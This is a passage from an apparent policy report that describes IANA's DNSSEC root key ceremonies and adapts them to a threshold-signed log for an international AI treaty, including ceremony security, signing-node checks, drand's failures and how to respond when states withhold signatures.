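The backups of the root key are encrypted, and IANA has split the encryption key among the seven recovery share holders, who are volunteers. Any five of them can reconstruct it. Each keeps a share outside IANA's safes, on a smartcard in a sealed bag, usually in a bank's safe deposit box near home. A thief who stole only the backups would also need to steal shares from five holders in different places to decrypt them.

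The shares protect only the backups. Ordinary signing does not require them because the HSMs already contain the key, so a recovery share holder may serve for years without being called on. A holder could easily lose a share in that time without noticing. IANA therefore takes an annual inventory in which each holder must prove they still have their share.

If a holder can't be found, IANA tries an emergency contact and tries to recover the share. If the share is returned, staff inspect its bag at a ceremony. They can give the share to a new holder if the bag shows no sign of tampering, but they have to consider the share compromised if they aren't sure where it has been.

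If two shares are lost, the remaining five are just enough for recovery, but losing a third would make the backups unreadable. As long as one HSM still works, IANA can create a new encryption key, make new backups and hand out new shares, but all seven holders have to attend. Replacing the shares leaves the root key unchanged, because a share by itself doesn't allow anyone to sign.

### Absent officers and the events of 2020

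A ceremony needs any three of the seven crypto officers, so it becomes impossible only if at least five are missing. If that happens, IANA first looks for another date. If it can't find one, it can ask officers to send their metal keys ahead in sealed packages. It drills the boxes open only if time runs out.

Two events tested these arrangements, both in early 2020. The first was the failure of a safe's lock in El Segundo, the day before a ceremony planned for 12 February. The volunteers were available and the key was intact, but IANA had to postpone the ceremony for several days while a locksmith drilled the safe open. The delay did no harm because Verisign didn't need the new signatures until 1 April.

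Then the pandemic made it impossible for most officers to travel. On 7 April, IANA amended its policy so it could sign further ahead than usual. On 23 April, a small group of staff held the next ceremony in El Segundo, using keys that officers had sent in advance. The officers watched remotely. The staff produced nine months of signatures instead of three, which covered the root through the end of March 2021 without another ceremony.

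Signing ahead creates a new risk that somebody could steal a signature months before it is needed. Normally no signature may expire more than 180 days in the future. Under the amended policy, IANA keeps the extra signatures at a facility and an off-site store, and passes each set to Verisign only when its expiry date comes within that limit. Executives at both organisations have to approve the arrangement.

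The pandemic ceremony kept the root running, but it also showed that the officers' presence matters little technically. They consented by mailing their keys to IANA, whose staff did the rest. If they had refused, IANA could have drilled open the safe deposit boxes.

### A compromised or lost root key

IANA has plans for two worse cases. In one, somebody has stolen the root key or calculated it, perhaps because its algorithm has failed. In the other, every HSM has broken, so nobody can use the key.

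| Problem | If at least one facility is usable | If neither is usable |
|---|---|---|
| Too few officers | Reschedule, ask for their keys or drill the boxes, then sign with the existing key | Create a temporary root key in an HSM elsewhere |
| Compromised key | Destroy the old key if possible and create a new one in another HSM | Create a temporary root key in an HSM elsewhere |
| Lost key | Restore it from a backup with five recovery shares, or create a new one if that fails | Create a temporary root key in an HSM elsewhere |

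If IANA can't hold a proper ceremony in time, it undertakes to publish an interim key within 48 hours. It then has to hold a ceremony to create a permanent key within 90 days, according to its *Root Zone KSK Operator Emergency KSK Rollover Plan* (2025). The interim key needs no approval from the crypto officers, so IANA can replace the key they guard without them. However, IANA can't make anyone accept the replacement, and resolver operators still have to trust the announcement on its website.

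If the key were lost, IANA would discover the loss at the latest when it tried to use the key at a ceremony, and Verisign would then have signatures for at least 33 more days. Publishing an interim key may take two of those days, and resolver operators must get at least 30 days' notice, which leaves one day to spare. Any resolver that didn't have the new key when the signatures ran out would stop working.

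A lost root key is harder to replace than a stolen one. IANA has to sign a key's revocation with the key itself, and resolvers that update automatically rely on a signature from the existing key to accept a new one. If the key is lost, IANA can't revoke it, and operators around the world have to install the new key by hand.

Two of IANA's documents seem to conflict on how to handle a compromised key. Under the disaster procedure, staff destroy the key, if possible, before they create its replacement, but under the rollover plan, a compromised key that isn't lost "MUST be revoked". Staff who followed the disaster procedure literally would destroy the only key that could sign the revocation. They would probably notice in time, but it would be better to find the problem in a rehearsal than in an emergency.

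### The move from RSA to ECDSA

The root key is still a 2,048-bit RSA key. In February 2026, ICANN proposed moving to ECDSA, whose signatures are much shorter. *Proposal for Root Zone KSK Algorithm Rollover* (Pavez, 2026) describes a plan to create the first ECDSA root key in 2027 and retire the RSA key by 2030. ICANN decided in May to go ahead.

The two keys would sign side by side for about two years. To keep the root servers' replies small enough during the transition, Verisign would shorten its RSA zone key from 2,048 to 1,536 bits. The shorter key drew the most objections. Critics pointed out that it is weaker and that keys of that length would remain in use for about three years. ICANN replied that each zone key is exposed for only about 110 days, which is too short to break it with current capabilities.

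ICANN's security advisers also asked why the side-by-side period had to last two years when resolvers that update automatically need only 30 days. ICANN answered that many resolvers don't update automatically, and that some of their operators wait months or years for new software. It also accepted the criticism that the plan had no criteria for deciding when to delay a phase, and promised to publish some.

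Neither algorithm is post-quantum. If ICANN keeps to its timetable, it will finish this change in 2030 and have about five years to switch to a post-quantum algorithm before NIST's 2035 deadline.

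## Adapting the ceremony to rival states

A log that issued a checkpoint every hour would need 8,760 signatures a year, while IANA holds only four ceremonies. Four are enough for IANA because Verisign's keys for the next quarter already exist, and IANA can sign them all with the root key in one afternoon. Nobody can sign a log's checkpoint in advance, because its root hash depends on entries that don't exist yet. Machines that are always online will therefore have to do most of the signing.

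### A root key and a standing key

Machines on a network are easier to break into than machines in a safe, so the states should create two keys. They would use a root key only in ceremonies, to sign a certificate for a standing key, which would sign the checkpoints. Each state would keep its share of the root key in an offline HSM and its share of the standing key in an online one. Many HSMs support only ordinary signing, so the states would need models that can run threshold software.

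A verifier installs the root public key once. For each checkpoint, it checks the root signature on the certificate, the certificate's dates and the standing key's signature on the checkpoint. If hackers steal four shares of the standing key, the states can certify a new standing key, and verifiers don't have to install anything.

DNSSEC also has two levels, but one company, Verisign, holds the lower key. In a treaty log, a state that held the standing key alone could sign a rewritten history without touching the root key, and one that held the root key alone could certify a standing key of its own and sign anything with it. Both levels therefore need a quorum, and forgery takes only as many states as the weaker quorum rule requires. The second level protects the log against outsiders who break into the online machines, but it adds no protection against four states that conspire, because they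 have four shares of each key.

The two levels also differ in how quickly a refusal takes effect. Under a 4-of-5 rule, two states that stop signing checkpoints halt the log within the hour. If they only refuse to renew the certificate, the log runs until the certificate expires. If the states hold a ceremony every six months and make each certificate valid for nine, they have three months to settle a dispute or repeat a failed ceremony. A root key that required both rivals would let either of them halt the log by missing a renewal, so renewals should follow the same 4-of-5 rule as checkpoints.

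A thief with four stolen shares can still sign a backdated checkpoint after expiry. Each new certificate should therefore include the size and root hash of the latest checkpoint, so that the root quorum confirms the log's history twice a year. Anyone shown a suspicious old checkpoint can then ask for a consistency proof between it and the certified one.

Sigstore, a free service for signing open-source software, has a similar structure. Its root keys protect several other keys, including the one for Rekor, its public log of software signatures. Sigstore's *A New Kind of Trust Root* set out the plan for its first root ceremony, on 18 June 2021. Five named people would create keys on hardware tokens during a live broadcast and publish the public keys in an online repository, where viewers could check them. All five would sign the first root file, and later changes would need signatures from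 a majority. Each person would sign with their own key rather than a share of a single key. Two of the five worked for Red Hat, so people from just two employers could form a majority.

Sigstore uses the hardware keys, with a default threshold of three, to sign the root file and the list of things it vouches for. It uses online keys to sign routine files that show the list is current. In its staging system, Sigstore keeps the online key in Google's cloud, and the root holders must sign to replace it. A single online key is tolerable there because a thief couldn't use it to add anything to the list. A treaty log's standing key would sign the log's contents, so one machine shouldn't hold it.

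Sigstore originally planned live meetings every four months, with each key holder serving about a year and a half. It has since moved to new software (Kukkonen, 2024, *Rewriting Root Signing*). According to Sigstore's instructions, holders now get a notice online, review the proposed changes and submit their signatures remotely. States could renew certificates in much the same way, but they have more reason to meet in person when they first create the keys.

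### Preparing for the first ceremony

Suppose five states want to create both keys with a 4-of-5 rule, and one of them hosts the ceremony. A country outside the group would be a better host, but any government can bug a building, so the plan should work even if the host cheats. States that preferred separate signatures would create their keys at home and bring only the public keys to the ceremony. They could skip joint key generation but would need most of the other steps.

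The states first agree on a script that gives every command, its expected output, who may stop the session and how to restart it. Each delegation brings its own copy, and the delegations compare hashes before they begin. If the host has slipped a late change into its copy, the hash won't match the others. All five delegations must consent to any departure from the script during the ceremony, and each records it.

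The states also need to rehearse the ceremony, and the rehearsal should include a failure. *Post-mortem following testnet outage on 21st of February* (McClurg, 2024) describes a failed ceremony on a test network for drand, a system in which independent organisations jointly produce random numbers. The leader aborted the session after an error, and the software then rejected any new attempt. It was past midnight for members in Asia, and the group eventually gave up. McClurg later realised that they could have continued if they had first asked the other members what their machines showed.

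A cheating host could create similar pressure by delaying visas, cutting the power or keeping delegates waiting until they are tired enough to skip a check. The other delegations would notice the delay but couldn't prove it was deliberate. The script should let any delegation postpone the session to the next day without giving a reason. IANA keeps the following day free for this purpose, as the agenda for its *Root KSK Ceremony 61* (2026) shows.

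Hidden cameras and antennas are more dangerous because the other delegations may never find them. Computers give off faint radio signals, and a well-equipped host might recover secrets from those signals. Under the 4-of-5 rule, a host with its own share needs only three more to get the whole key. Resharing at home wouldn't help after that, since the old shares could still reconstruct the same private key. Each delegation should therefore bring its own shielded booth and work inside it on battery power.

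Each state also brings its own computer, HSM and spares. The Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations forbids a host to open or detain a diplomatic bag, and a delegation can guard the equipment overnight. Tampering might break a seal or leave marks, though a skilled team might leave no trace. The host would still have to tamper successfully with the equipment of three delegations, whereas one success would be enough if all five shared a machine, as at an IANA ceremony.

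On the morning of the ceremony, each delegation computes the hash of its software and compares it with the value its reviewers approved at home, which could reveal that someone altered the disk on the way. The delegations also exchange and record the hashes, so that if a flaw is found years later, they can tell which states used the faulty version. A matching hash can't prove what another state's computer is running, but the states don't have to trust one another's computers, because the key-generation protocol checks the messages those computers send.

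### From key generation to publication

Before generating the keys, the delegations must confirm who is sending the messages they receive. Each reads out the hash of its identity key, and the others compare it with the value they received earlier from that state's foreign ministry. If the host had substituted its own key for India's to read or change India's messages, the hashes would differ. drand's *Security Model* describes a simpler method, in which one coordinator collects everyone's public keys and sends out the list, but participants have to assume the coordinator is honest, which rival states can't do.

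The states then run the key-generation protocol once for the root key and once for the standing key. Each machine sends only a few kilobytes, so the delegations could exchange messages by scanning QR codes instead of connecting the machines by cable. The protocol's checks would expose any bad values the host sent. If the host refused to finish, nobody would accept the key because the final transcript would lack the host's signature. Either tactic would delay the others by a day without benefiting the host.

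Next, every group of four makes a test signature with each key. These ten signatures show that no one has secretly raised the threshold. The script fixes the test text in advance, and no verifier should be able to mistake that text for a certificate or a checkpoint. Otherwise the host could propose a "test message" that was really a certificate for a standing key it had made at home. To prevent this, each machine shows its own delegation the full text and refuses to sign anything that isn't in the script. After the tests, the states sign the real certificate, which each delegation again reads on its own screen.

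All five delegations sign a joint record containing the transcripts, the hashes, the certificate and a list of everything that went wrong. Each films the ceremony with its own camera and takes home a complete copy. If the host edits its video or removes an awkward incident from the record, the other four delegations can use their copies to show the change.

Each delegation also makes an encrypted backup of its shares, restores it on a spare machine and produces another test signature before sealing the backup in a numbered bag. The trial restoration is easy to skip, but backups can fail. *Operational Signing Keys*, from a project called Shyft, reports that the only recoverable copy of the project's April 2026 root key was on an encrypted device that later became unreadable. Shyft's lower-level keys still worked, so it could keep signing software while it created a new root. A host that copied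 a state's backup would also need the decryption key, which the delegation should carry separately, and if the host swapped the bag, the seal number would be wrong.

The riskiest time is just after key generation, when all the shares are in one building. The host could send in soldiers, seize all five HSMs, and spend years trying to open them. The states should publish the root public key only after every delegation has reported that its shares are safely home. If anything goes missing on the way, they discard the key and start again before any verifier has relied on it.

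All five governments then publish the root public key on the same day, from their own capitals. If the host announces a different key, everyone can see that it doesn't match the other four. Similarly, each drand node publishes the public key it calculated, so outsiders can compare them.

After that, the root shares don't have to leave home again. To renew a certificate, each state can take its HSM out of the safe while observers from the others' embassies watch, and the states can exchange messages over several days. McClurg reports that drand's members had "ceremony fatigue" after many sessions that made people get up very early or stay up very late. The new version of drand's software lets members join a resharing at any time during a week.

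### Signing what someone else displays

On 21 February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion in ether from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea. Several people at Bybit had to approve any transfer from the exchange's wallet, each with a separate key on a hardware device, and the thieves didn't steal any of the keys. They broke into the computer of a developer at Safe, the company whose website Bybit used to prepare transactions, and changed the website's code. The altered website showed the signers a routine transfer but sent their devices a transaction that gave the thieves control of the wallet. The devices showed the real transaction only in a technical form that was hard to interpret, and the signers approved it.

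The quorum didn't help because every signer relied on the same website. A treaty log could fail the same way. If the log operator supplied the signing software, or a dashboard that put a green tick beside each valid checkpoint, an attacker who broke into the operator's systems could get all five states to sign a rewritten history. Each state therefore needs its own program to read the exact bytes it is about to sign and, if possible, its own copy of the log so that it can recompute the root hash.

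### What a signing node checks

A signing node is the computer that operates a state's online HSM and controls whether it contributes a partial signature. The node keeps a permanent record of the last checkpoint it signed. Suppose India's node last signed a checkpoint for 1,200 entries, dated 14:00, and its clock now shows 15:00.

| Proposed checkpoint | What India's node does |
|---|---|
| 1,260 entries, dated 15:00, with a valid consistency proof from the 1,200 | Signs |
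| 1,150 entries, dated 15:00 | Refuses, because the log has shrunk |
| 1,260 entries, dated 15:00, but the consistency proof fails | Refuses, because someone has changed or removed an old entry |
| 1,260 entries, dated 18:00, with a valid proof | Refuses, because the time is implausible |
| A second checkpoint for 1,260 entries, with a different root hash | Refuses, because it has already signed one of that size |

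The consistency proof has to start from the checkpoint in India's own record. If the operator could choose the starting point, it could choose one from the rewritten history. Before a restored node signs anything, it has to get the latest checkpoints, which its backup won't include. It can get them from the other states.

The size rule matters most when two requests arrive almost together. The node must save the new size and root hash before it releases its partial signature, or it might approve both requests. If the signing session has to restart, the node can safely sign the same checkpoint again with new nonces. In an hour with no new records, the operator can add an empty entry so that each checkpoint still has its own size.

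The time check stops the operator from backdating records. Suppose a state starts a training run on 3 March without permission and adds the approval on 5 March. The operator might try to date the checkpoint 1 March, but the nodes' clocks would show that the date was wrong. A date far in the future would also be harmful, because the next correctly dated checkpoint would seem to predate it.

Nodes should accept or reject the operator's date but never correct it, because they must all sign identical text. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) describes a related system. Independent servers register a commitment to some private data, and a later random number from drand determines which items the owner must reveal. The servers reject commitments with implausible times and refuse a second commitment under the same name, even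 after deleting the first. In tests where each server chose the random number according to its own clock, a one-second spread in arrival times caused disagreement about a third of the time. When the submitter fixed the choice in advance, servers that accepted a commitment never disagreed.

Strict time limits also caused failures. When submitters relied on a source that often lagged, all three servers accepted only 39 of 70 commitments. With a better source, they accepted 126 of 140. Karamuk and colleagues used one-second margins and ran everything on a local test system. An hourly log could allow a five-minute difference and rarely reject an honest checkpoint.

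These checks can let a dishonest operator shut out one state. The operator could send India one version of the 1,260-entry checkpoint and the other four states a different version. India's node would sign and record its version, while the other four would complete theirs. India's node would then refuse every later checkpoint because none would match its record. If the operator did this to two states, the log would stop.

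To prevent this, the operator should sign every proposal, and the nodes should compare the proposals they received before any of them contributes. A node would proceed only if at least four nodes, including itself, had the same proposal. India would then see that the others had a different version, and it could show everyone the two conflicting proposals, both signed by the operator. This adds one round of messages, which takes a fraction of a second.

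Each node should also publish a signed list of the checkpoints it has approved. Otherwise, a dishonest operator could obtain a valid checkpoint and withhold it until it became useful. Karamuk and colleagues use similar lists to stop a data owner from hiding an unfavorable draw.

### A network that signs every three seconds

The best evidence that independent organisations can sign together around the clock comes from drand, which is run by the League of Entropy, a coalition of 15 organisations according to drand's website. Their computers produce partial BLS signatures and combine them, and the hash of the result is a random number that nobody could predict or choose. The older network produces a number every 30 seconds. A newer network called quicknet, launched in August 2023, produces one every 3 seconds, according to drand (2023). Quicknet therefore makes as many signatures in about seven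 hours as a log signed hourly would in a year.

The drand production network launched in July 2020 (drand, 2020). That December, its members tried to expand it from 18 nodes to 22, with a threshold of 12. drand's *Mainnet resharing ceremony* (2020) records that a bug prevented the change but didn't interrupt the supply of random numbers, and that the members completed the expansion a week later. The threshold must always be more than half of the nodes. Some members run more than one node (Protocol Labs runs three), so the number of nodes overstates the number of independent holders.

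drand's status page showed no downtime on the production network in the 90 days to 28 February 2026, although the only individual nodes it tracks are the three at Protocol Labs. This is impressive, but drand has an easier task than a treaty log. On quicknet, the message to sign is fixed by the round number, so the members have nothing to check and no reason to object. The network also has more room for absences. With a threshold of 12 out of 22, it can lose ten nodes and keep signing, while a 4-of-5 log can lose only one.

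The test network shows how quickly spare nodes can be lost. In May 2023 it had 12 nodes and a threshold of seven. Two nodes failed to complete key generation, one member didn't update its software, and a new employee at another member accidentally overwrote a key. By February 2024 only eight nodes were working. Then a software update caused connection problems, and the network stopped for about 45 minutes. None of the earlier losses had stopped the network, so it would have been easy to put off repairs. The parties to a treaty log should treat the loss of any node as urgent, because under 4-of-5 it leaves them with no spare.

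The worst problem in drand was a security flaw in the version released in June 2024, which McClurg (2025) describes in *drand v2.0 security post-mortem*. The software accepted administrative commands through the same connection that nodes used to communicate with one another. One operator could therefore have started a resharing, accepted it on the other members' behalf, removed them one at a time and lowered the threshold until that operator could recover the whole key. The members fixed the flaw in February 2025. McClurg is confident that nobody exploited it on a major network, because other members would have noticed at once.

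Reviewers had read every line of the new version of drand, about 70,000 lines of changes, and outside auditors had checked the cryptography, but the flaw was found by someone at a member organisation who was writing a separate version in another programming language. That is a good argument for having each state write its own signing software, even though it costs more. The states should also make their nodes accept administrative commands only from a keyboard in the state's own facility, and accept a new group or threshold only with a certificate from the root key.

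## When a state refuses to sign

If a state's signing node stops responding, its power supply may have failed, or its government may have ordered it to stop. The other holders often can't tell which. They have to decide how long to wait and whether to continue without the missing state, and most ways of continuing give someone a reason to cause an outage.

### Six ways to withhold a signature

| What happens | What the others see | What they can prove |
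|---|---|---|
| The state stays away from a ceremony | An empty seat | That it was absent, but not why |
| It withholds partial signatures | Silence from its node | Very little, because a dishonest coordinator could have discarded its messages |
| It sends bad partial signatures | Values that fail the check | Who sent them, if the state signed its messages, but not whether it meant to |
| It keeps raising objections | Prompt answers that never include a signature | Whether a technical objection is correct |
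| It leaves the treaty | A formal notice with a date | That it chose to leave |
| War, sanctions or visa rules keep it out | An empty seat or silence, and a complaint | Often very little, because each side blames the other |

A state that submits bad partial signatures probably does the least harm, because the coordinator can identify them and, under ROAST, continue with other holders. A state that stays away from a ceremony can prevent key generation, but under a 4-of-5 rule its absence doesn't stop the others from renewing a certificate.

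Objections are harder to handle because some of them will be right. If a node reports a failed consistency proof, the operator may have rewritten the log, and the other states can find out in seconds by running the same check. They can't check a complaint that a rival has underreported its chips this way. But states don't vouch for those figures by signing, so the treaty could list the technical grounds for refusing and require states to record any other complaint as an entry in the log. A state could then refuse on other grounds only by doing so openly.

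Arms-control treaties usually require several months' notice of withdrawal, which would give the other states time to find a new holder, but nothing physically prevents the departing state from switching off its node on the day it gives notice.

### Silence and deadlines

On 8 August 2019, an explosion during a rocket engine test near the White Sea killed five Russian nuclear workers. Russia hosted seven of the test-ban network's radionuclide stations, which detect radioactive material in the air. Some of them stopped sending data two days after the explosion, and by 13 August only two were still transmitting, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russian Weapons Accident Raises Nuclear Concerns*. Two more had resumed by 20 August.

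Russian officials told the CTBTO that the stations had "communication and network issues". VOA (2019) reported that it was unclear what had caused the outage or whether Russia had tampered with the stations. Russia's deputy foreign minister then said sending the data was voluntary, according to The Moscow Times (2019).

Arms Control Wonk's *The Odds of Simultaneous Multiple Independent Detector Failures* (2019) considers how likely several stations were to fail at once. For a rough estimate, CTBTO's *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2025) puts average data availability for stations of this type at 95.53% in 2024. If each of seven stations is silent 4.47% of the time, independently of the others, at least five are silent together about 1/290,000 of the time. Coincidence is therefore a poor explanation, but a fault in a shared communications link or an order from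 Moscow could silence several stations.

The holders of a treaty log's key would face the same uncertainty, which they could reduce by offering the silent state another way to reply. A FROST holder sends only 96 bytes per checkpoint, which a diplomat could read out over the telephone. A separate ML-DSA-44 signature is 2,420 bytes, which fits in one large QR code that an embassy could deliver on paper. Neither method would be practical every hour, but one signature a day would show that the government was willing to sign. If the government can deliver a protest note but doesn't deliver a QR code, a network failure doesn't explain the missing signature.

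The treaty also needs a deadline, because the other states may never learn why one has gone silent. It could allow a few missed hours, require an explanation and a signature by another channel after 24 hours, and count the state as absent after seven days, whatever the cause. A much shorter deadline would turn ordinary breakdowns into diplomatic incidents, while a state could deliberately refuse to sign for several weeks without consequences if the deadline were much longer.

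### New START, the test ban and Iran

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each side to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads and let each inspect the other's bases. *Understanding the Dispute Over New START* (Bugos, 2023) describes how Russia withdrew its cooperation in stages. The two countries had paused inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and in August 2022 Russia refused to let them resume. That November it called off a meeting of the treaty's commission at the last minute. The protocol required the meeting within 45 days of the requested date. When Russia didn't reschedule it, the US State Department found Russia noncompliant on a second count, according to *Russia Suspends New START* (Arms Control Association).

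In February 2023 President Putin suspended the treaty, although it had no provision for suspension. Russia argued, among other things, that sanctions kept its inspectors from getting visas and arranging travel. The United States replied that the inspectors had the visas they needed and that flight routes were available. In June, as Sentinel Colorado reported, the United States revoked the inspectors' visas in retaliation for the suspension, so at least part of the obstacle Russia had described then existed.

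The United States also withheld its data updates from March 2023 and its notifications from June. It called these steps lawful countermeasures, but they didn't bring Russia back. The US State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) expresses high confidence that Russia did not engage in large-scale activity above the limits in 2024. But Russia was probably close to the warhead limit for much of the year, and the department couldn't rule out that it had exceeded the limit by a small number.

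New START expired in February 2026. Moscow had offered to keep the treaty's limits, but Washington declined talks, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). On 19 November the American, Russian and Chinese presidents announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement contained no steps towards limits, as Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) points out.

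Russia also withdrew its ratification of the test-ban treaty in November 2023, saying it was matching the United States, which had signed but never ratified. The treaty takes effect only when 44 named states have all ratified it, and 35 have. Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026) reports that total ratifications, including those by states not on that list, reached 179 in 2026, and that the Russian government blames the United States for the deadlock. Lenta.ru's *Посол России раскрыл причину невступления в силу договора о запрете ядерных испытаний* (2026) reports that Grigory Berdennikov, who led Russia's delegation in the negotiations, instead attributed the deadlock to Russia's own position on the terms of ratification.

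The test-ban treaty hasn't taken effect, but its monitoring network is running because the signatories let it operate provisionally. The network had 293 certified stations at the end of 2025, according to CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). One of them, in China, was certified that year even though China hasn't ratified the treaty. But nobody can demand an on-site inspection until the treaty takes effect. A log treaty should therefore let ordinary checkpoints begin before every named state has ratified.

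In Iran, the effects of war and refusal are hard to separate. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and Iran has not let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) into those sites since. Another war began on 28 February 2026. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reported in November that the agency's only inspections in the previous quarter had been at the undamaged Bushehr power plant. Four Western governments said that the agency had been without "continuity of knowledge" of Iran's highly enriched uranium, meaning an unbroken record of where it was, for a year and a half.

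The agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, told the Security Council in October that Iran was legally obliged to grant access (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026). In November Iran told the agency that the security situation made even talks on resuming inspections impossible (APA, *Iran lehnt Vorschlag für Gespräche zu Atominspektionen ab*, 2026). Iran's ambassador said that blaming Iran for the disruption would reverse cause and effect (Press TV, *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026). If a log treaty's remedies applied only after the parties agreed on who was to blame, a dispute like this could delay them for years.

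### One rival stops, then an ally

Suppose the United States, China, India, Brazil and Japan sign a checkpoint every hour under a 4-of-5 rule. If the United States stops signing because of a trade dispute, every checkpoint now needs signatures from the other four. If each node is available 95% of the time, all four are available 0.95⁴, or 81.5%, of the time. The log misses four or five checkpoints a day, which does little harm because the next checkpoint covers the same entries.

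On 10 March Japan stops signing too, in support of its ally. The last checkpoint, from 9 a.m. that day, covers 48,000 entries. China, India and Brazil have only three key shares between them, so they can't sign another checkpoint.

Even after the refusal, the last checkpoint still proves that those 48,000 entries were in the log by 9 a.m. on 10 March. Anyone with a copy of the log can show that a particular entry was among them, without a new signature or any help from the operator.

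Entries added after the last checkpoint have no such protection. If the operator adds 900 more during March, it can delete or rewrite any of them without contradicting a valid checkpoint. A reader who has only the last checkpoint also can't tell whether the log has stopped or the operator is hiding newer checkpoints.

If both states return on 31 March, one new checkpoint fixes the contents of all 900 entries. Their dates remain doubtful because the signatures show only that somebody added them between 10 and 31 March. A state could have started a training run without permission and backdated the approval. Inspectors would have to compare the entries with other evidence, such as electricity records.

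### Halting the log or lowering the threshold

The simplest response is to leave the log stopped until one of the two states returns. Nobody could get a false checkpoint signed without a fourth state, but a pair that stopped signing to hide a training run would have succeeded. The treaty could discourage a halt by saying that no approval for a large training run counts until a full checkpoint covers it, so the pair would hold up their own training too. Even so, states that had fallen behind in AI might be glad to stop everyone, and a state prepared to train without approval would lose nothing.

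Another option is to lower the threshold after a delay. If three signatures became enough after 30 days, China, India and Brazil could restart the log on 9 April. But this rewards whoever causes the outage. Suppose those three wanted to sign a false history and couldn't find a fourth state to help. They could cut the other two off for 30 days, perhaps by having the host block their connections, and the treaty would then let the three sign alone. Even without sabotage, they would have little reason to settle a dispute on day 25 if they could sign alone five days later.

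The delay is also hard to enforce. The states would have to create the 3-of-5 key in advance, and any three of them could use it immediately, so verifiers would have to reject its signatures until 30 days had passed without a full checkpoint. If three states controlled a verifier's connection, they could hide the full checkpoints from it for 30 days and then present their own.

It would be safer to let an absent state stop the clock by delivering a signature through any channel, including an embassy. A state could then keep the threshold at four if its network failed, but not if it refused to sign. A reluctant state might sign only once every 29 days to keep its veto, but with two states missing, each of those signatures would complete the quorum and give the log a full checkpoint.

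### Checkpoints marked as below quorum

The three remaining states could instead publish checkpoints marked as having only three signatures. With separate signatures this takes no preparation, since readers can see who signed. With a threshold key, three shares can't produce a valid signature, so the three states would have to sign with their identity keys.

These weaker checkpoints would fill much of the gap in March. If the operator later changed one of the 900 entries, the change would contradict statements by three governments. The dates would also be easier to trust because each government would have checked them against its own clock.

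The main danger is that readers might treat the weaker checkpoints as full ones. A dashboard might show the same green tick for both, or the three states might get used to running the log alone and stop trying to bring the others back. The weaker checkpoints should use a different format that ordinary verification software rejects. They could serve as evidence in a dispute but shouldn't be enough to validate an approval or admit a new member.

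If the absent states return and object to an entry the others recorded while they were away, they should add their objection to the log instead of demanding that the operator remove the entry, since removing it would contradict the three-state checkpoints. With these restrictions, publishing below quorum seems the best immediate response because it preserves evidence and gives the three states no new power over the log.

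### Excluding the absent states

The remaining states could also replace an absent holder by resharing the key. Under 4-of-5 this normally takes four cooperating holders, so it would be possible between 3 and 10 March but not after Japan stopped cooperating. The other states would therefore have a reason to expel the United States quickly, before an ally could join it, even though waiting might have ended the dispute.

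Repeated exclusions could also give a small group control. Suppose four states expel the fifth and adopt a 3-of-4 rule. Three of them can then expel the fourth and adopt 2-of-3, after which any two can sign. Because resharing leaves the public key unchanged, outside verifiers might not notice. The treaty should require a replacement for every excluded holder and keep the threshold at four. It should also require the states to publish each change with their separate signatures.

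Excluding a rival may be pointless even if the procedure is fair. A log meant to reassure China and the United States about each other's training runs isn't much use to China once the United States has left.

### A reserve share

A reserve 3-of-5 rule based on Simmons's prepositioned schemes could restart the log without relying on a clock. A court or another neutral body would hold the piece that activates the shares.

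In the toy arithmetic modulo 101, suppose the reserve private key is 42 and the court holds 90. The five states hold 3-of-5 shares of 53, because 53 + 90 = 143, which leaves a remainder of 42. All five states together can learn only the 53. If they didn't know the public key, every possible private key would still be equally likely. In a real system, only one private key matches the public key, but nobody could practically calculate it. When the court accepts that the log has stopped, it makes a partial signature with its piece, and any three states add theirs to produce a valid signature under the reserve public key.

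A forger would still need four parties, because the court takes the place of the missing state. For a reserve checkpoint to conflict with an ordinary one, at least two states would have to sign both, since any four of the five states must include at least two of any three. The court would also have to miss the conflict. This weakens protection less than simply lowering the threshold to three would.

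The court could release its piece instead of joining each session, but it would need a way to withdraw permission later. Simmons considered this problem for a missile battery returning to normal after an alert. The officers keep their old shares, so both the activating piece and the launch code have to change. The code could change every day, or the missile's controller could store a list of codes and move to the next one on a recall. The controller would also output a number that nobody could obtain any other way, proving to the commander that the recall had worked.

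Changing the reserve public key is a log's equivalent of changing the launch code. The states could prepare a separate reserve key for each month, and verifiers would accept each key only for checkpoints dated in that month. If the court released its piece of the March key, that wouldn't expose the April key, though three states could still backdate a checkpoint to March. Keeping the court in every signing session is simpler, and the court can stop taking part as soon as the absent states return.

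The reserve depends on the court's judgement. If the court agrees to every request, three states can create an outage and then ask for its help, but the reserve is useless if it never agrees. The states may also struggle to choose a body they all trust. One discouraging sign is that the American, Russian and Chinese presidents criticised the International Criminal Court in their joint statement in November 2026.

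### What the states can sign in advance

The holders of a treaty log's key can't sign checkpoints in advance, the way IANA signed nine months of key lists in 2020, because they don't yet know the root hashes. If a state signed a blank checkpoint, the operator could fill in any history it liked.

States can sign temporary permissions in advance, such as the nine-month certificate for the standing key. If the scheme uses separate signatures, a state that expects a network failure could also authorise a neutral body's node to sign in its place for 72 hours. The authorisation should include its expiry date and require the node to make the usual checks.

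A state can't reliably cancel an authorisation early, because verifiers that haven't heard about the cancellation will still accept it. A 72-hour authorisation allows enough time to repair many faults and limits the damage if the other node misuses it. A nine-month authorisation could keep the log running through a political dispute, but few governments would let somebody else sign for them that long. A government that planned to refuse wouldn't issue one, so authorisations mainly help with accidents.

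### The price of an indispensable signature

A state whose signature the others can't replace may demand something in return, even something unrelated to AI. An article in Lawfare argues that Russia tried this with New START. Russia kept its legal relationship under the treaty but made its compliance conditional on American concessions over Ukraine. Bugos quotes the analyst Heather Williams, who thought this was probably an attempt at leverage and that it had failed. China likewise declined to follow up on nuclear talks with the United States after a meeting in November 2023, citing American arms transfers to Taiwan.

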